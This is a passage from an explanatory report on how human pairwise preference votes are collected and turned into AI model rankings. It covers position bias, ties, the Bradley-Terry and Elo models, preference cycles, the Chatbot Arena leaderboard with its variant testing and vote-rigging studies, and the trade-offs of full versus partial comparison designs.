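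Volunteers have limited time too. The PDF reports on DSArena average 13 pages, and Sun and colleagues suggest that users often skim for the main findings instead of checking the whole method. This may favour reports with clear charts over those with careful statistics.

### Hiding names and randomising sides

If annotators know which company's model wrote an answer, the company's reputation can affect their choice. Like Arena, DSArena reveals the models' names only after the vote. Hiding the names is especially important in DSArena because the user picks one of the two models before the comparison and might favour its answer if they could identify it.

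Researchers may also need to hide automatic scoring results from annotators. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators see a reference answer but not the automatic scores or which response the automatic scorer preferred. If they saw these, their agreement with the scorer would be weaker evidence that it was right.

Researchers also have to decide which answer goes on which side. Some people may favour the first answer they read, or the one on the left. Sun and colleagues include this possibility in one of their statistical models. Leaving out the terms for features such as report length, it is

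P(A wins) = s(δ + η_A − η_B)

where η_A and η_B are the strengths of the models in positions A and B, δ is the advantage of being in position A, and s again turns the total into a probability. If δ is 0, position makes no difference.

With δ = 1, a deliberately large value, the model in position A wins 73% of comparisons between two equally good models. A developer who always put the new model in position A would report a 73% win rate for a model no better than its rival. Randomizing the sides would put the new model in each position about half the time, so its win rate would be about 50%.

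Position preference makes real differences between models look smaller, even when a study randomises sides properly. For example, a model that would win 75% of the time without any position preference might win 89% of the time in position A and 52% in position B, for an average of 71%.

DSArena randomises which side each report appears on, and its main ranking uses no other correction for position preference. The researchers add δ, which estimates that preference, when they analyse which features of a report, such as its length or number of charts, are associated with winning. They don't report the value of δ, so the study doesn't show how strong the preference was.

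Counting how often each position wins can give a first warning that labellers prefer one position. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) reports people's choices in 13,952 comparisons of written arguments. On logic, argument A won 44.6% of the time and B won 41.0%, with ties making up the rest. A was also slightly ahead on the other two qualities. Position preference could produce this pattern, but so could a tendency to place stronger arguments in position A. The gap would be good evidence of position preference only if the researchers had assigned positions at random.

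Which model's answer is labelled A should be random for every pair. If one model always stayed on the same side, annotators might recognise its style after a few pairs and start judging the model instead of the answer. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) includes example instructions that tell annotators not to assume that A is always the same model.

### Forced choices, ties and strength scales

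DSArena requires users to pick a winner, whereas InstructGPT's annotators could call a tie and were encouraged to do so when two outputs seemed similar in quality. The effect of a tie option depends on how often people use it and how researchers handle the ties.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines ties on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena). The median tie rate was 11.4% across pairs of models, but 21.1% for closely matched models. Researchers who drop ties therefore lose the most data on closely matched models and make the winner's lead look larger.

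Suppose 100 people compare two models, with 45 preferring the first, 35 preferring the second and 20 calling a tie. If the researcher drops the ties, the first model wins 45 of 80 votes, or 56.25%. If each tie counts as half a vote for each model, it wins 55%. In general,

lead with ties as half-votes = (1 − t) × lead without ties

where the lead is the distance from 50% and t is the share of ties. Here the lead shrinks by a fifth, from 6.25 points to 5.

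A forced choice makes the 20 undecided people pick a winner. If they choose at random, the expected result is again 55%, with some added noise. If they pick the longer answer or the one on the left, they bias the result, mostly in close contests, where a small bias can change the winner. A tie option is therefore usually better for measuring small differences, although annotators can use it to avoid difficult decisions.

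A tie option can also affect how well people and AI judges seem to agree. In the study of arguments, people chose a tie in 14% to 18% of comparisons, while some AI judges did so in more than 60%. Larger models chose ties less often.

A strength scale records whether a preference is slight or clear, but this affects the result only if researchers use the extra information. Anthropic's workers chose from a row of buttons running from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other. Anthropic told them to press a button near the middle if the replies were equally good or bad, especially if both had serious problems. Bai and colleagues then dropped the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight, so a moderate preference counted as much as a very strong one. Dropping the weakest preferences kept many arbitrary choices out of the training data, but it left less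 evidence about cases in which both replies failed.

### When annotators use AI tools

Annotators may consult a chatbot while they work, sometimes with the researchers' permission. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models, had guidelines for its human annotators that covered the use of both language models and web search. A search can help an annotator catch a false claim. But if the annotator asks a language model which answer is better and accepts its choice, the study records an AI preference as a human one.

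Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how strongly AI suggestions influence people. Their 410 crowdworkers read excerpts from community conversations and marked the themes in each one, such as mistrust of vaccines, rather than comparing answers. Five people labelled each excerpt, and only some groups saw a language model's suggestions.

GPT-4's suggestions had a large effect on which labels annotators chose, but saved no time. The majority vote included about 40% of the suggested labels when annotators could not see the suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they could, depending on how the page displayed them. Annotators applied one theme, basing decisions on data, to 4 excerpts without suggestions and to 19 when they saw the suggestions as text. They also agreed with each other more, because they had all seen the same suggestions.

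Labels that people make after seeing an AI's suggestions are a poor test of that AI. Schroeder and colleagues measured GPT-4's accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed labels and wrongly added ones. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the labels people made on their own and 0.79 against the labels they made after seeing GPT-4's suggestions. An AI judge would probably also score higher if annotators had consulted a similar model before choosing between two answers.

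### Excluding bad data and dropping contested pairs

Researchers have good reason to remove labels that contain little or no information about preferences. The study of personal details in chatbot answers excluded 151 of 972 judgements because the pair was incomplete, the participant had failed an attention check or the participant's behaviour was otherwise abnormal. But disagreement between careful annotators is informative, because it may mean that the answers are about equally good or that people want different things.

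Dropping the pairs that annotators disagree on raises measured agreement without making the annotators any more careful. In a hypothetical dataset of 100 pairs, 95% of annotators choose the same answer on 60 easy pairs, and they split 55% to 45% on the other 40. The average majority is 79% across all 100 pairs, but it rises to 95% if the researchers drop the 40 contested ones.

Dropping contested pairs can change which model wins. Suppose model P wins 31 of the easy pairs and model Q wins the other 29, while Q narrowly wins all 40 contested pairs. Q wins the full dataset 69 to 31, but P wins the filtered one 31 to 29. The filtered result is correct for pairs with an obvious winner, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know which model people prefer overall.

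For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues had between 9 and 19 people judge each pair of images, and trained their reward model only on pairs above a 95% confidence level. They also report more agreement in their dataset than in its predecessor, and present this as a sign of better construction. Some of the improvement may come from the images themselves, because the new dataset includes high-quality photographs, and it is easy to choose between a good photograph and a poor generated image. Training on confident pairs protects the reward model from accidental errors, but gives it little evidence about images on which tastes differ.

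*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used an even narrower selection. Participants who repeated some comparisons three days later seemed less consistent about "slightly better" choices than about "much better" ones, though the repeat test was too small to be sure. The study therefore trained and tested its reward model on only the 291 clear preferences. The model predicted 72.8% of them correctly, but that figure doesn't cover the other 530 valid judgements, which were ties or mild preferences.

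Excluding annotators who often disagree with others can narrow a dataset in the same way. Bai and colleagues had workers review one another's conversations and found that those who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. The more sophisticated the conversation, the harder it was to say which reply was better. If the researchers had dismissed the workers with the lowest scores, they would have lost some of the most demanding conversations in their data.

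Researchers can keep contested pairs without treating the majority's choice as certain if they record the share of votes for each answer and train the reward model on those shares. An 11 to 8 split then trains the model to predict a 58% chance that a person prefers the majority's answer, while a unanimous vote trains it to predict a chance close to 100%.

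## How do individual choices become a ranking of models?

Once researchers have decided which labels to keep, they usually combine them into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that takes the strength of each opponent into account. Simply counting wins can mislead because models don't all face the same opponents. A model that wins 70% of its comparisons with weak rivals may be worse than one that wins 50% against strong ones.

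### From votes to scores

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced the formula in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry set it out formally in 1952, according to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each AI model i a score s_i, and the chance that model i beats model j depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

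Two models with equal scores each win half the time. A model whose score is 1 higher than its opponent's wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 raises that to about 88%. Thurstone's law works in much the same way but uses the normal curve, and it usually gives similar results.

Suppose people prefer model A to model B in 60 of 100 comparisons, and model B to model C in 60 of another 100. A 60% win rate corresponds to a score difference of about 0.405. If C's score is 0, then B's is 0.405 and A's is 0.811, and the formula predicts that A would beat C about 69% of the time, even though nobody has compared them. This makes it possible to rank hundreds of models without comparing every pair.

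With more models, the results rarely fit together so neatly. A computer therefore searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, by maximising the log-likelihood

log L = Σ log P(winner beats loser)

where the sum runs over all the votes. An expected result hardly moves the scores, but an upset moves them a lot. A win that the current scores gave a 10% chance pulls on them nine times as hard as a win they gave a 90% chance. The search ends when each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

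The best-fitting scores can still be wrong about particular pairs. If people also compared A with C 100 times and A won only 55, the fitted scores would imply that A beats B about 55% of the time, B beats C about 55% and A beats C about 60%. The recorded win rates would be 60%, 60% and 55%. The scores would match each model's total wins, but every pair's win rate would be off by about five percentage points.

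The basic formula does not account for ties, so Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*).

Reward-model training uses the same formula, minimising the negative of this log-likelihood. Unlike a leaderboard, a reward model can score answers that nobody has compared.

Elo ratings, best known from chess, also use this formula, but on a different scale:

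P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_i − R_j)/400))

One unit of s is worth about 174 Elo points, so A's lead over B in the example is about 70 points. The traditional Elo method also updates the ratings after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted result)

Here a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and K scales the change in rating after each game. Recent games affect the rating most, which is useful for rating a chess player who is improving. But a released AI model usually stays the same, so the order of its votes shouldn't matter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arena started with Elo but now uses the Bradley-Terry model. Arena still reports scores on an Elo-style scale.

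### When preferences form a cycle

Suppose voters compare each pair of models 100 times, and A beats B 60–40, B beats C 60–40, and C beats A 60–40. Each model has won 100 of its 200 comparisons, so the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. Someone reading the ranking would think it made no difference which model they used, even though voters had a clear favourite in each pair.

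A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even if each person's preferences are consistent. One voter might rank three models A > B > C, a second B > C > A, and a third C > A > B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is called the Condorcet paradox, after the eighteenth-century mathematician who described it.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about how people's rankings vary, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of answers grows. A large set of answers offers many opportunities for a cycle. A hundred answers contain 161,700 groups of three, and a cycle in any one of these groups would count, even if it involved only the worst answers. The result therefore doesn't show that cycles are common or that they affect the best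 answers.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports cycles among real AI models, using automatic measurements in place of human votes. The models had taken MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For each subject, the researchers compared the models on three measurements at a time, chosen from six that included accuracy, running time and output length. Each measurement counted as a vote for whichever of two models did better on it. At least one cycle appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects.

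That count is high partly because the researchers tried 20 combinations of measurements for each subject and counted the subject if any one of them produced a cycle. Accuracy and speed also often conflict, since a slower model may be more accurate. People who judge the same answers for overall quality probably disagree less, so the result is weak evidence of how common cycles are in human votes.

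If human votes contain cycles, Bradley-Terry scores cannot represent them. Fang and colleagues explain this by comparing the number of win rates with the number of scores. The 427 models on Arena's text leaderboard form 90,951 pairs, and each pair could have its own win rate. The Bradley-Terry model has to derive all of these win rates from the differences between 427 scores.

More flexible models can represent cycles, but they are harder to fit. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that no model of this general type can represent cycles if its log-likelihood is concave. A concave function has no false peaks, so a computer can find the best-fitting scores by repeatedly moving uphill. Their alternative gives each item several scores, as if for separate qualities, and decides each comparison by majority vote across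 those qualities. Three qualities are enough to represent cycles of any length.

Researchers who use the ordinary model can still look for hidden cycles by comparing its predictions with the actual results for each pair. In the example, the model would predict 50% for each pair, but the actual result would be 60%.

### What the scores assume

Bradley-Terry scores measure quality on a single dimension, but models can be good at different things, so the overall ranking depends on what people ask. Suppose model X beats model Y on 70% of coding prompts and 40% of all other prompts. If half the prompts are about coding, X wins 55% of the time overall. If only a fifth are, X wins 46% of the time and ranks below Y.

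This matters more because the mix of prompts and voters on Arena has changed. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Arena also retires older models, so their votes come from an earlier mix of prompts than the votes on newer models.

Singh and colleagues simulated the effect with four models and two kinds of task. Votes came mostly from the first kind of task in the first half and from the second kind after that. When all four models stayed in, they finished in the order A, B, D, C. When D retired halfway through, the order became B, A, C, D. The simulation shows that retirement can change a ranking. It doesn't measure how much retirement has changed Arena's, because the simulated models had very uneven abilities (B beat D 90% of the time on one task and 20% on the other).

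Retiring models can also leave too few comparisons between older and newer ones. The Bradley-Terry model needs a chain of comparisons linking every model to every other. If no chain connects two groups of models, the votes contain no information about which group is better.

The model also assumes that votes are independent, but a hundred votes from one person who likes short answers are not equivalent to votes from a hundred people. Repeated prompts cause a similar problem. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 prompts that Arena had sent to models from the AI company Cohere and found that about 20% were exact repeats. If researchers treat related votes as independent, the scores will look more precise than they are.

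### Arena's scores and what they mean

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company that sells detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* that these sales had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026. Arena therefore ranks models made by some of its own customers.

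On 22 November 2026, Arena's main text leaderboard used 9,241,799 votes. Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520. About a third of the votes concerned software and IT, and Arena publishes a separate ranking using only those votes, which Gemini 4 Carbon led by one point. Arena also publishes other leaderboards, including an Alignment Index that tracks failures by AI agents.

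As with Thurstone's values, only the differences between scores are meaningful, and each difference can be converted into a win rate. The table counts each tie as half a win.

| Gap in points | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% |
| 7 (first and second place) | 51.0% |
| 34 (first and fifteenth place) | 54.9% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

A voter would barely notice most differences between the models near the top. From fifth place to fifteenth, each model was at most 3 points ahead of the next. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 91 points behind the leader and cost about a hundredth as much, but it would still be expected to win about 37% of comparisons between the two.

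Small gaps also take many votes to confirm. If two models were compared only with each other and never tied, it would take about 116,000 votes to shrink the 95% margin of error to the size of a 2-point lead, but only about 50 for a 100-point lead. In practice, each model's results against other opponents also help determine its score.

LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the company's public ranking software, gives an example with margins of error, using a public dataset of votes from 2025. Four models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were within 5 points of one another, with margins of about 6.5 to 10 points either way. Their order could easily have been different with another sample of votes, which readers can't tell from the ranks alone.

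### Private testing and unequal sampling

Even a precise score can mislead if a developer has chosen which score the public sees. Singh and colleagues examined data on about 2 million votes and 243 models. Researchers at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena, led the study. The team found that some developers had tested many unreleased variants of a model on Arena and could then release whichever did best. They counted 27 variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon that were tested between January and March 2025. They identified the developers mainly by asking the anonymous models who had made them, so the counts are approximate.

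Choosing the highest score creates a bias because every score includes some luck. If a developer tests several identical copies of a model, one of them will probably score higher than it deserves. In symbols, if ŝ_1 to ŝ_N are the estimated scores of N equally good variants, then

E[max(ŝ_1, …, ŝ_N)] > E[ŝ_1]

where E means the average over many repetitions.

Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena itself by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

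Arena replied that the difference between the identical copies was ordinary statistical noise, because their margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can pick the higher-scoring copy still benefits from the noise.

The size of the benefit is less certain. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants in one place, and a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 in another. Arena objected that the simulated gain depended on how widely the researchers had chosen to spread the variants' scores. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes came in.

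A rough calculation supports Arena's figure for the gain from luck alone. With 3,000 votes against equally good opponents and no ties, random error in a score has a standard deviation of about 6 points. The luckiest of 50 identical models would on average score about 14 points too high, and ties would reduce this somewhat. Larger gains require variants that differ in how much voters like them.

Arena sees nothing wrong with such gains, since a good test should help developers find their best model. But a variant can win votes without being better in other ways. New votes will correct a score that was high by chance, but not the bias from developers choosing a variant that suits the tastes of Arena's voters.

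Developers with many models on Arena also receive more of the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to about 34% of a day's votes, compared with up to about 3% for a model from the smaller company Reka. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, whoever made them.

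Showing one model more often makes its score more precise, but not necessarily higher. Arena also weights votes to adjust for unequal sampling. But weighting can't undo the advantage of having more data to train on. To estimate that advantage, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model on different amounts of Arena data. Without Arena data, the model won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B on the Arena Hard benchmark. When Arena data made up 70% of its training material, it won 49.9%. Its MMLU score did not improve, going from 66.5% to 65.9%.

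Arena pointed out that an AI judge, not human voters, had decided these comparisons, so the experiment doesn't measure how far a model would climb on the real leaderboard. It still shows that training on Arena's prompts can greatly improve a model's results on similar prompts without improving its general knowledge.

### The Llama 4 episode

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 is a public example of the problem. Meta's announcement gave a score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" (quoted in Willison, 2025), which put it second, behind only Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. LMArena later said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the Llama 4 Maverick model on Arena was a version customised to appeal to people (quoted in Willison, 2025).

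LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons to show what voters had liked. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, and often contained emoticons. The downloadable version had a plainer style, and when LMArena tested it, it ranked below rivals that were already months old.

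Llama 4's LMArena score did not show how the released model would perform, because people had voted on a customised version that differed from it. The votes were still valid as preferences for the customised version's answers. In Meta's defence, heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not expressly forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name.

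By November 2026 the released Llama 4 Maverick ranked 260th on Arena. Newer models were bound to push it down, but it also ranked eight places below Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B.

### Rigged votes and narrow leads

Developers or others could also try to raise a model's rank by casting dishonest votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tests two ways to do this on about 1.7 million past votes. In the simpler one, the attacker identifies the favoured model's anonymous answer, for example from a hidden pattern in its text, and always votes for it. This is slow because each model appears in only about 1% of comparisons.

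The second attack also uses comparisons in which the favoured model doesn't appear. Since the scores depend on one another, a vote against a close rival can help the favoured model overtake it. A few hundred new votes were enough to improve a model's rank. The researchers simulated the attack with past data, so they didn't show that anyone had manipulated the real leaderboard.

Careless votes can distort the ranking. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

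Huang and colleagues asked how many genuine votes they would have to remove to change the leader. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between the top two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated all the scores. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough to move GPT-4-1106-preview into first place, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview.

In the two removed votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have the greatest effect on Bradley-Terry scores, so one loss to a weak opponent can lower a leading model's score more than an ordinary loss to a strong one.

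Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader, and the two models were successive versions of GPT-4 with almost equal scores. The result is good evidence that their order meant very little, but it doesn't show that a weak model could reach the top in the same way. Sports rankings can be just as sensitive. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team in a ranking of NBA results.

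The ranking from MT-bench, an older set of 80 carefully written questions, was much more stable. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 human votes to change the leader. They suggest that expert annotators and better questions made it more stable. MT-bench also compared only six models, which may have left larger gaps between them.

### What Arena changed afterwards

Arena has responded to several of these problems. In September 2025 it began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The next day it introduced a "preliminary" label for models it had tested anonymously before release, which stays until the model has received enough new votes after release. In January 2026 Arena began applying its filters more consistently, such as to votes cast after an answer had revealed the model's identity, which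 changed the rankings only slightly.

Arena's rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, now cover what happened in the Llama 4 case. If a developer wants a score published when a model first appears on Arena, ahead of its full release, it must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Arena also promises a public list of retired models. Anyone can check the ranking calculations with the published software, although Arena releases only part of its data.

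In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. These votes made the scores more precise, but they also shifted the mix of prompts behind the ranking towards longer, harder ones and more coding. Arena also found that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the chat. It added terms for both effects to the Bradley-Terry formula, much as it already adjusts for the style of answers.

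Arena did not adopt the main recommendation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which was to publish the score of every variant a developer tests. Singh and colleagues also proposed a strict limit on the number of variants, such as three at a time. Arena's rules still let developers test several variants, with no stated maximum, and withdraw a variant during testing. A developer can therefore keep trying variants until it finds one that Arena's voters especially like, and new votes from similar people will tend to confirm its high score.

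## When is it worth comparing every pair of categories?

Arena's 427 models form far too many pairs for voters to compare each one often, so its ranking relies on the Bradley-Terry model to fill the gaps. A study of a few categories, such as values or kinds of harm, can compare every pair directly. This is called an exhaustive category-pair design, or a full design for short. With n categories, it covers

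n(n − 1)/2

pairs. It is usually worth the cost when the list is short and the researcher wants to know about particular pairs, such as honesty and kindness, as well as the overall order. If only the order matters, a well-chosen selection of pairs can often give a similar result for less work.

### Judging the categories or judging examples

The quickest way to compare every pair of categories is to ask about them by name, for example "Which matters more, honesty or kindness?" The answers show which priorities people state in general, but not what each person means by "honesty" or which of two actual chatbot responses that person would choose.

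The other version asks annotators to compare example answers for each pair of categories. Suppose a user shares a weak poem and asks whether to enter it in a competition. One answer points out the poem's faults and the other praises it. Over many such examples, the share of votes for the honest answer shows how often annotators prefer honesty in those situations. This is closer to how annotators' choices train a model, but the result depends on which examples are used. The answers may also differ in other ways, so if the honest ones are usually longer, some annotators may be choosing them for their length.

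The two versions can disagree. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested both on 24 language models, using 16 values that included truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They asked each model which of two named values should take priority, then had it choose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side every time, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely across models and was only about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B, where 1 would mean the same order. People may be more or less consistent than these models, but the result is a good reason not to substitute one version for the other.

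### Cost and precision

Suppose a study has ten categories, and therefore 45 pairs. The researchers write 20 examples for each pair, and three annotators judge each example. That makes 900 examples and 2,700 judgements, or 45 hours of work at a minute each. Each pair receives 60 votes. If the votes are independent and fairly evenly split, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.25 / 60) ≈ 0.127

or about 13 percentage points either way. Even a 60–40 result would not be clear evidence that people prefer one category to the other.

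The real margin is larger because three people judge each example. If one poem is so bad that everyone chooses the honest answer, the second and third votes add little to what the first showed about honesty and kindness in general. The usual correction multiplies the margin by

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of annotators per example and ρ is the correlation between votes on the same example. If ρ is 0.3, the margin rises to about 16 points. If ρ is 1, so that all three annotators always agree, the 60 votes are worth only 20 and the margin is about 22 points.

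Using 60 examples with one annotator each would bring the margin back to about 13 points with the same number of judgements. But the researchers would have to write three times as many examples, and they couldn't see whether annotators disagree about the same example. The number of different annotators matters too, because if the same three people judge all 900 examples, the study measures their preferences thoroughly but shows little about anyone else's.

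If 60 people each compare all 45 pairs of category names, the total number of judgements is the same. Each pair then gets votes from 60 different people, so the 13-point margin is about right.

Each category's overall win rate is more precise than its result in any one pair, because it draws on nine pairs and 540 votes. If the votes are independent, its margin is about 4 points. A study can therefore be large enough to rank the categories but too small to estimate preferences within a particular pair precisely. Reducing the margin for every pair to 5 points would take about 385 votes per pair, or more than 17,000 in total. Even if people were evenly split on all 45 pairs, about two would appear to have a clear winner by chance, with results outside the 95% margin.

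The cost rises roughly with the square of the number of categories:

| Categories | Pairs | Judgements at 60 per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 600 |
| 10 | 45 | 2,700 |
| 16 | 120 | 7,200 |
| 22 | 231 | 13,860 |
| 3,307 | 5,466,471 | about 328 million |

### What full coverage adds

When every pair is compared equally often, each category faces the same opposition, so researchers can compare simple win rates without correcting for weak or strong opponents. A random sample of pairs can lose this balance. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023), each AI judge compared all 105 pairs of 15 language models on 50 questions. That made 5,250 examples, too many for the human annotators, who judged a random 750 instead. Some models appeared several times in that sample and others not at all.

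Comparing every pair also avoids having to estimate missing results. If honesty beats kindness and kindness beats privacy, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that honesty also beats privacy. But people might favor privacy over honesty in some cases, such as when an honest answer would reveal a friend's medical history, and only a direct comparison can find such an exception. Ten categories form 45 pairs, and nine score differences are enough to place the categories on a single scale, which leaves 36 further results for checking that scale.

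### Counting circular choices

Comparing every pair also lets researchers check one person's choices for cycles, such as preferring honesty to kindness, kindness to privacy, and privacy to honesty. A cycle of three is called a circular triad, and in 1940 Kendall and Babington Smith proposed counting these triads to measure how consistent a person's choices are.

Ten categories form 120 groups of three, or triads. The three choices within a triad can come out in eight ways, two of which are circular, so someone choosing at random would produce 30 circular triads on average. The maximum is 40, because the triads overlap and can't all be circular at once.

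Researchers don't need to inspect all 120 groups. *The Effects of Object Shape, Fidelity, Color, and Luminance on Depth Perception* (2020), a study of how near virtual objects seem on a handheld screen, gives a formula that needs only the number of comparisons each item won:

c = n(n² − 1)/24 − ½ Σ (w_i − (n − 1)/2)²

Here c is the number of circular triads and w_i is the number of wins for category i. If ten categories win 9, 8, 7 and so on down to 0 comparisons, c is 0. If five win 5 comparisons each and the other five win 4 each, c is 40.

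For an even number of categories, the coefficient of consistency is

ζ = 1 − 24c/(n³ − 4n)

With ten categories, this is 1 − c/40. A perfectly consistent person scores 1, but random choices score about 0.25, not 0, so a researcher needs the random figure for comparison. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of where people like labels to appear beside points on a map, calculated the coefficient for each participant with software that also gives the number of circular triads expected by chance.

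The count of circular triads is more sensitive to some mistakes than to others. If someone ranks ten categories consistently but once chooses the last over the first, that slip creates eight circular triads. Reversing two adjacent categories creates none, because the choices still fit a ranking. A high count may therefore come from a few misclicks, while careless choices between similar categories can go unnoticed.

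A low count doesn't prove that a single scale fits the data well, either. In simulations, *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) found that a version of Kendall and Babington Smith's test often missed a poor fit because it checks only three items at a time. A method that combined evidence from all the comparisons was much better at detecting it.

If annotators can call two categories equal, their answers can conflict without forming a circle. For example, a person might call A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefer A to C. According to *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017), four items can produce at most two inconsistent triads without ties and four with them. The limit of 40 for ten categories therefore applies only if annotators must always prefer one category to the other.

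Researchers can also count circular triads in the majority results, but chance can easily create one when votes are close. In the ten-category study, three 60–40 results that formed a cycle would be weak evidence of a real one, since each falls within the 13-point margin around an even split. Still, once the data are complete, the check needs no extra comparisons and no ground truth, which is why *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) recommends it for rankings made by language models.

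### When some of the pairs are enough

Many of the comparisons in a full design, which compares every pair, may have predictable results. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, point out that comparing the best and worst images in a set adds little, because everyone gives the same answer. They simulated people judging five items, each preferred to the one before it by 75% of people. The full design compared all ten pairs, and the partial design compared the four pairs of neighbours. For the same total number of comparisons, the partial design was about as accurate and gave more stable results. With ten items, the partial design would need nine pairs instead of 45.

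This simulation suited the partial design because it assumed that researchers already knew the likely order. That is reasonable for copies of an image compressed by different amounts, but researchers studying people's values are often trying to discover the order. The simulated people also judged everything on one scale, so there were no cycles or exceptions for the partial design to miss. A chain of nine pairs could not have detected any, because it gives only nine results from which to estimate nine gaps, so some set of scores will fit almost any pattern of votes.

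The better design also depends on how far apart the categories are. Suppose ten categories are about equally popular, and a researcher has 2,700 independent votes. A chain of nine pairs would have 300 votes per pair, and a full design would have 60. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the full design would still measure the gap between neighbours just as precisely, because their results against the other eight categories also provide evidence about that gap. It would measure the gap between the two ends of the chain with a third of the chain's error. When the categories are far apart, many pairs have one-sided results that add little information, and the chain measures the gaps between neighbours better.

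A researcher who doesn't know the order can use early answers to choose later pairs. *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (Van Buskirk, Hohmann and colleagues, 2026) did this in a survey of 3,510 American academics, who each compared journals and conferences from a personal list. The survey first paired these venues at random, then matched winners with winners and losers with losers. Finally, it paired any venue that had appeared in fewer than three comparisons with others of similar rank.

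About 300 people went on to compare every pair on their lists, which let the researchers test the method. They calculated rankings from only part of each person's answers, taken either in the survey's order or in random order. Rankings that used the survey's order approached the complete ranking with fewer answers and predicted the unused answers better.

This is stronger evidence for partial designs than a simulation would be, because real people made the choices. However, the 300 who finished may have been unusually keen or had short lists, and academics know the journals in their field well. Across the whole survey, only 3.3% of choices contradicted the person's own ranking. When people are this consistent, most of their answers to the remaining pairs are probably predictable. People may be less consistent about abstract values, which they rarely have to rank.

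Choosing close pairs also affects any test of how well a ranking predicts people's choices. Van Buskirk and colleagues expect their rankings would have predicted a larger share of the answers if everyone had judged all their pairs, because the survey concentrated on the difficult ones.

For ten categories, a sensible compromise would be to collect 20 votes on each of the 45 pairs, which takes 900 of the 2,700 judgements and is enough to reveal large exceptions. The researchers could then use the remaining 1,800 on pairs that are close or especially important. Each category would no longer be compared with the others equally often, so the overall ranking would need fitted scores instead of simple win rates.

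### Exhaustive comparisons in alignment research

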